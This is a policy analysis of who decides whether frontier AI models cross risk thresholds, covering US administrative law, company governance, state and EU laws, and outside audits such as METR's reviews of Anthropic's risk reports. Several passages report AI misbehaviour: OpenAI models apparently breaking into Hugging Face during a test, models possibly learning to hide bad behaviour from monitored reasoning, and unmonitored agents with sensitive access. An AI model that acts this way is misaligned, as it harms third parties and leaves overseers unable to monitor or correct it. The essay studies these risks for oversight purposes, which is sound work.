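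Court review of the FDA favours drug companies. A company can challenge a refusal to approve its drug, but people who think the FDA has been too lenient often cannot sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the FDA's relaxed rules on the drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured the doctors themselves.

### What courts decide and what they leave to agencies

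For 40 years, US courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court said that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" may do so.

A year later, the court told judges to defer to agencies in environmental review. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court had rejected the federal rail regulator's 3,600-page impact statement for paying too little attention to the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent and held that judges should accept an agency's choices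 about what to study, and in how much detail, if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

The case was about the contents of a full study, not whether to require one. But the court's reasoning also covers judgments about which effects are significant, because those judgments also depend on facts and predictions.

Suppose a group sues an agency for approving a new road without a full study. If the two sides disagree about whether "significantly" in the law covers effects that are beneficial on balance, the judges decide what the word means. If they disagree only about whether 300 extra lorries a day would be significant, the judges will probably defer to the agency. Many disputes are harder to classify, and an agency that wants deference has a reason to present its interpretation of the law as a judgment about the facts.

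A US law against AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk" would raise the same questions. Judges would determine whether "unreasonable" allows benefits to offset risks, unless Congress gave that decision to a regulator. The regulator would have more freedom to decide whether a particular model's risk was unreasonable. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying who defines the term.

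### Who decides at AI companies

| Company | Who makes the decision | Who oversees it | Can the overseer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Policy requires their approval only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | Yes |
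| Google | An "appropriate governance function" | Corporate governance bodies | Not specified |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Board | Not specified |

At Anthropic, staff experts write each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Under the 2025 policy, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, such decisions went to both bodies before the company moved forward. The two executives also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

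In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. The review cannot block a release, though it can embarrass the company.

One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. Staff can report to another executive instead, and they must have a way to bring complaints about the officer to a board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so although they have no vote, it would be hard to hide a weak argument from all of them.

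**OpenAI.** The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can reverse their decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the company made binding promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. One was that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions.

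The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. This is better evidence of a working check than a policy clause, though the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

The committee's independence is less certain. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that by late October it would appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit, but it had not yet done so. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had its own staff.

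The release of Astra shows what can happen when one company holds most of the powers. OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, and the company had promised to update it before any model got there. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had taken some care, delaying parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. But it had not published the promised update, so outsiders had no earlier standard for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient.

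It is also somewhat unclear who produces the evidence at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

**Google.** Google's framework does not identify the "appropriate governance function" that decides whether residual risk is acceptable. An earlier version named several internal councils. In a separate responsibility report, Google (2026) states that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. The report also describes a council on artificial general intelligence that includes board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Readers of the framework alone could not tell whether the forum decides if residual risk is acceptable or only checks that someone else has decided. *Google DeepMind's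 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the framework's new governance section "thin".

Under Meta's current framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, whereas the 2025 version referred only to a leadership team. But Meta states in one passage that either of them may approve deployment, and in another that the Chief AI Officer must approve it. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director, which could make it hard for the director to insist on a delay.

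### What the law leaves to companies

The AI laws in force in Europe and California, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, leave most release decisions to companies.

| Law | Threshold words | What the company decides | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities"; "systemic risk" | Whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets in advance if it follows the EU code | Decide which models the strictest rules cover, demand safeguards, and restrict or recall a model |
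| California's SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk" | Its own capability thresholds, and whether to release | Penalize a company for breaking its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "Catastrophic risk" | Much the same as in California | Penalize a company for breaking the law's transparency and reporting rules |

The EU gives the state the strongest role of the three. The European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also order safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. The company first decides whether to release the model, and the Commission can overrule it.

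California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition is fairly precise about the harm but gives no probability. The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify such risks, but lets them choose those thresholds.

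New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that version, the state could have gone to court over the release decision itself. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

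If the state can penalize a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that this has happened with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The older *Preparedness Framework* provides for outside testing in some cases, while the newer document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. OpenAI still uses both, but California can more easily penalize it for breaking the newer, weaker one. That framework also describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment", which a prosecutor would find difficult to prove wrong.

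Three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block the release of dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so developers might have little warning of what the regulator would block.
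- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. The state would then help produce the evidence as well as judge it.

A power to approve releases and a power to block them have different results when the regulator does nothing. Suppose developers finish 30 advanced models a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine 10. If every release needs approval, as new drugs do, the other 20 models have to wait. If the regulator can only block releases, those 20 reach the public unexamined, and a government could weaken the law by cutting the regulator's budget.

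### Arguments over developer control

Developers know their models best. Their staff can test versions without safeguards, inspect the training data and watch how colleagues use a model before release. They can also act quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI published its warning about Astra the day after reaching the conclusion behind it. The FDA, by contrast, normally takes about ten months to review a new drug. METR spent 11 weeks assessing the pace of research at Anthropic, which released its next models 11 days after the project ended. A regulator that needed several months for each decision could be judging models that their developers had already replaced.

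Developers do not always know what their models are doing. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that the test did not need to stop. An outside evaluator might have missed the same signs, but would have had less reason to keep the test running.

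The main objection to letting developers decide is that a developer receives much of the benefit of a release but bears only part of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and give users another $1 billion in benefits, but has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion in total benefits. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Its executives could estimate every figure honestly and still find the release profitable.

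Moving the decision to a government would not remove every conflict of interest. Officials may want a powerful model for the military, or fear losing a race with another country. The Aduhelm and Elevidys approvals also show that public officials can overrule their own experts to approve a product, even when they own no shares in the company.

The companies want governments to do more. Anthropic favours third-party judges of safety arguments, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. OpenAI's proposal concerns who produces the evidence, but even if a government tested models well, the company could keep the right to interpret the results.

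Who decides could also depend on which way the decision goes. A company could declare on its own that a model had crossed a threshold and apply safeguards the same day. It would need an outsider's agreement to declare that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were sufficient. This would keep most of the benefit of acting quickly to prevent harm, and add a check where the company has most to gain from a favourable answer. It would also delay some harmless releases, and the outsider would need enough staff and access to examine the company's claims properly without holding up decisions.

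### A role for the affected public

People who never use a model can still suffer from its misuse, which is a good reason to give them some say in how much risk is acceptable. Expertise in measuring risk does not entitle companies and regulators to decide how much of it other people should bear.

Polls show strong support for outside control. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 percent thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its choice of questions may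 have affected the answers.

These results are more useful for deciding who should have the power to stop a model than for setting a risk limit. "Proven safe" would rule out nearly every model if people meant it literally. Researchers could learn more by asking people to choose between pairs of policies, as the FDA did with weight-loss devices. One policy might offer faster medical research with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a major attack, and the other slower research with a 1-in-10,000 chance. The answers might still be unreliable, because many people find it hard to tell such small probabilities apart.

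Public involvement can also favour the people who are easiest to organize. Families of boys with Duchenne pleaded with the FDA to approve Elevidys, and they had good reason to, since their children were running out of time. Patients whom a drug will harm in the future cannot testify because they do not yet know who they are. AI has the same imbalance. Businesses that depend on a model can lobby for its release, but a small hospital that an attacker will later use the model to break into does not know that it has a reason to object.

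The public is better placed to help write a threshold than to judge whether a particular model has crossed it. A citizens' panel could spend several weekends hearing from experts and then recommend a limit on the annual risk of a catastrophe. It would have much more trouble judging whether 300 failed attempts to get around a model's safeguards were enough evidence that the safeguards work, and a company could not safely show it the details of a test of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons.

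## Auditing a threshold decision

A company that cannot safely publish its tests of a model's weapons capabilities can still show them to an auditor who agrees to keep the details secret and publishes an opinion on the threshold decision.

A procedural audit checks that the company followed the required steps, and a substantive audit checks that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a company's policy requires outsiders to attack a model's safeguards before release. They make 300 attempts, all of which fail, and the company releases the model. A procedural auditor confirms that the tests took place, that the testers attacked the version the company released, and that the right executive approved the release after the tests. A substantive auditor asks whether the testers were skilled enough for 300 failed attempts to be good evidence that the safeguards work.

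A company can pass a procedural audit and fail a substantive one, or the reverse. If it followed its procedure but used inexperienced testers, it has little evidence that its safeguards work. If experts did the testing but the executive signed a day too early, the company broke its procedure, though its safeguards may be excellent. Procedural audits are cheaper, and two auditors who see the same dates and signatures should agree. Substantive audits require experts and confidential data, and two good auditors can disagree in good faith.

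### What the record has to contain

Both audits depend on what the company wrote down at the time.

| Part of the record | Procedural audit | Substantive audit |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold as worded beforehand | Did staff fix the wording before they saw the results? | Did staff interpret the wording fairly? |
| Evidence | Did staff run every required test on the right model? | Are the results reliable, and did staff leave any out? |
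| Inference | Is there a written argument? | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? |
| Dissent | Could staff object, and did someone reply? | Does the reply answer the objection? |
| Decision-maker | Did someone with the authority sign before release? | Did that person see the unfavourable evidence? |
| Later changes | Did someone date and approve each change? | Would any change alter the conclusion? |

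Auditors can easily overlook when a company defined the terms of its threshold. If staff define "robust" after learning that 3 of 300 attacks succeeded, they can choose a definition that allows three successes. The evidence also has to include tests that the company ran but did not use, because a company that reported only the best of five tests could write an argument with no visible flaw.

### Records in drug approval and environmental review

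Under a 2007 law, the FDA must publish the documents behind its approval of a drug with a new active ingredient. The benefit-risk table is a small part of this package, which must also include a summary of the reviewers' conclusions, any disagreements within the team, and how officials resolved them. Once a scientist's review is final, neither the scientist nor a manager may alter it. An official who overrules a reviewer therefore has to leave the written objection unchanged and respond to it.

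Until recently the FDA seldom published the letters in which it declines to approve a drug. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of them, for drugs it later approved. That September it added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had abandoned, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Company press releases had been a poor substitute for the letters. When FDA staff compared 61 letters with the corresponding releases in 2015, the releases covered only 14 percent of the agency's statements.

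Refusals help an auditor locate a threshold because approvals alone show what evidence was enough, but not what evidence was too weak. The FDA's refusal letters are less useful than an approval package, though, because they mostly list a drug's deficiencies and the FDA removes trade secrets before publishing them.

In environmental cases, US judges generally consider only the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided, so the agency cannot justify its decision with better reasons offered later. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The transportation secretary had approved the route of a highway through a Memphis park without a written explanation, and government lawyers defended the decision with statements prepared for the lawsuit. The court held that these statements were not an adequate basis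 for review and sent the case back to be reviewed on the full record. The case arose under a law that protects parks, but courts apply the same principle to environmental reviews.

Agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of the administrative record, so judges may never learn that a staff biologist objected to a project. The FDA's packages document dissent better. Judges also defer to agencies on most technical questions, so they focus more on whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision than on whether the decision was right.

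### Audits in AI policies and laws

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Report on time and shared the unredacted version with enough employees, but would not examine whether the risk was low.

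Anthropic's separate external review covers the substance of a report and is mandatory for heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed the automated research threshold. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that are legally necessary. They assess whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any are relevant to a disagreement.

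The policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against using teams whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

The review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments 30 days after that. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then, so the comments could arrive more than five weeks after their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

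Anthropic also examines its own work. Its policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of the August 2026 report. An outside auditor can start from disclosures like this. The same report includes a section where Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk, but that review is not independent.

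The EU's code of practice requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators mostly supply evidence. For example, they might report that 12 percent of novices completed a laboratory task with the model's help, without having any say in whether that rate is acceptable.

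With a law signed in July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. Even so, an auditor who compared the documented safeguards with those in use might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers earlier.

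### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR then reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's misalignment section for METR, which reviewed the research section separately.

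| Report | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | Review before publication; it made no changes | Agreed that the risk was low |
| February 2026, automated research | The report and other non-public material | Not given in METR's summary | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this |
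| August 2026, misalignment | Only the internal version of the report | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part; it used neither | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| August 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

The October 2025 review shows how a substantive audit can find a problem that a procedural auditor would miss by checking only that a checklist was complete. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, one of which was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing about bad behaviour may learn to stop writing about it without behaving any better. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details,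 the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

Other parts of that review were less thorough. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to check whether their accounts matched, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power and efficiency had grown between models, and it could not publish the answers.

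METR's criticisms also became milder as Anthropic revised the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. This is partly a success because the audit improved the report. But readers of the final review cannot tell how good the company's reasoning was before outsiders corrected it, and they need to know that to judge how far to trust a report that no outsider has reviewed.

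METR dealt with this problem in 2026 by publishing two versions of its review of the February research section. One covered the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the other covered expected corrections. METR recommended that readers use the original. METR (2026) likewise reviewed both the February 11 and March 3 versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

In its original review of the research section, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release,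 including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have missed how weak the argument for it was.

Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similarly mixed conclusion about misalignment in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

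Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. But veto power makes published reviews harder to interpret. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and blocks three of those four. Readers see seven reviews, only one of which is unfavourable. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that Anthropic has not done this. A promise to disclose every review it commissions, including any it blocks, would be better evidence.

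Some of METR's other work gave Anthropic more control. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, though METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. METR disclosed these terms in a note on independence, so readers can give the summary less weight than a review that Anthropic could not edit.

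### What METR could not publish in November 2026

Anthropic has since given up some of this control. On October 15, 2026, it announced that six METR staff had begun to receive company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

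An auditor may be allowed to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. In its November 5 assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR received more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

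The public benchmark analysis is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. Because of the redactions, readers cannot tell how much the hidden evidence should narrow that range. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one. Readers also cannot check the acceleration of 1.97 implied by one indicator, because the figures METR used to calculate it are in Anthropic's private report.

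Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits. That judgment is easier to defend when the finding is used to support the broad claim of a speedup than when it is used to decide whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment or ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. However, outsiders cannot easily test it. In 2025, METR had examined the pilot report's redactions, found them justified and identified the few that affected its assessment. The material redacted in November was much more important to the findings.

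A second audit team could examine the same evidence under the same duty of secrecy without first seeing METR's conclusions. If both teams independently estimated that progress had doubled, the public would have better grounds to believe it, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything more. A second audit would take staff time and expose the secrets to more people. It would help only if the second team could choose its own methods rather than just check METR's calculations.

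### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An auditor with full access can still be unable to reach a conclusion if the threshold is unclear. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The *Preparedness Framework* links that level to several kinds of safeguards. One kind protects against misalignment, such as a model carrying out an attack nobody asked for while the company uses it internally. OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place.

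The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. It argued that this also violated California's SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also said it would clarify the wording. Critics answered that the clause was already clear enough and that OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy.

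The two sides disagreed about the meaning of the clause and about the model's abilities. If High cyber capability alone triggers the safeguard requirement, OpenAI broke its framework however little autonomy the model had. A procedural auditor could establish this from the release date and a list of the safeguards in use. If the clause also requires autonomy, the auditor must decide whether indirect tests are good enough, which is a substantive question.

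OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card, so critics could object to it. But when a company first publishes an interpretation with the release, outsiders can't tell whether staff had always held it or adopted it that week to avoid a delay. A dated note written before the tests would have settled this. Companies could also promise to follow the stricter reading of an ambiguous clause until they amend it. OpenAI would then have had to add the safeguards or publicly change its framework before release. This rule would sometimes force a company to take precautions it never intended, but the company wrote the clause and can amend it.

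### A worked audit

Suppose a company's policy allows it to release a model only if the safeguards are "robust". Its record of the decision reads:

> We tested the safeguards extensively and found them to be robust. Leadership approved the release.

A second assessor could not use this record to reproduce the finding or reach a different one, because it omits how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and how many successes the company would have tolerated. She cannot complete a procedural audit either, because the record lacks dates and the name of whoever approved the release.

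The company could have written this instead:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold, set on March 3 | Safeguards are robust if we can be 95 percent confident, using a one-sided limit, that fewer than 2 percent of attacks by skilled outside testers succeed |
| Evidence, April 14 to 25 | Twenty testers each made 20 attempts on the release version. Three of the 400 attempts succeeded, all by the same tester. We ran no other tests. |
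| Inference | The success rate was 0.75 percent. The upper limit is 1.9 percent, so the safeguards are robust. |
| Dissent | An engineer objected that 20 attempts by one person are not independent. The head of security replied that testers had varied their methods. |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, on May 2, after reading the objection |
| Later changes | No changes to the threshold or the model before release on May 6 |

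The assessor can now complete the procedural audit by comparing these entries with the original files. She can also repeat the calculation and get 1.9 percent. The record must include the words "one-sided" because "95 percent confidence" alone would allow either a pass or a fail. A one-sided limit leaves a 5 percent chance that the true rate is higher, while the usual two-sided interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end. The two-sided interval would raise the upper limit to 2.2 percent, and the safeguards would fail.

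A substantive audit could reach a different result because of the engineer's objection. If each tester essentially repeated one method 20 times, the company has 20 independent results, not 400. One of the 20 testers succeeded, a rate of 5 percent, and the upper limit calculated the same way is about 22 percent. The assessor would have to read the test logs to see how much the methods varied. She might conclude that the head of security was wrong and the model should have failed. Even then, she and the company would disagree only about whether the attempts were independent, and they could settle that by hiring more testers.

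### The box-ticking objection

A common objection to auditable rules is that people learn to satisfy the rule and forget its purpose. The company in the example could hire testers with good credentials but little reason to try hard, and it would pass the 2 percent test with its records in order. Staff might also stop improving the safeguards once the upper limit reached 1.9 percent.

This is a serious problem for procedural audits used alone. A substantive auditor can reject a case that satisfies every written rule, for example because the testers gave up after an hour. The auditor can also add a few attacks the company did not know about in advance, so that staff cannot prepare only for the tests in the rule. A vague rule would not prevent box-ticking either, because the company could write that it "found them to be robust" without hiring any testers.

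A better argument against fixing detailed rules too early is that an official pass mark could give a bad test more authority than it deserves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before anyone has settled how to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She points out that companies do not make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

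The poor state of the science is a good reason to keep revising the tests, and to let auditors give a verdict such as "unproven" when no method is adequate. It is a much weaker reason to delay keeping records, because a company can already date its thresholds, list all of its tests and preserve objections. For example, because someone had recorded which questions employees left blank, METR could report that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
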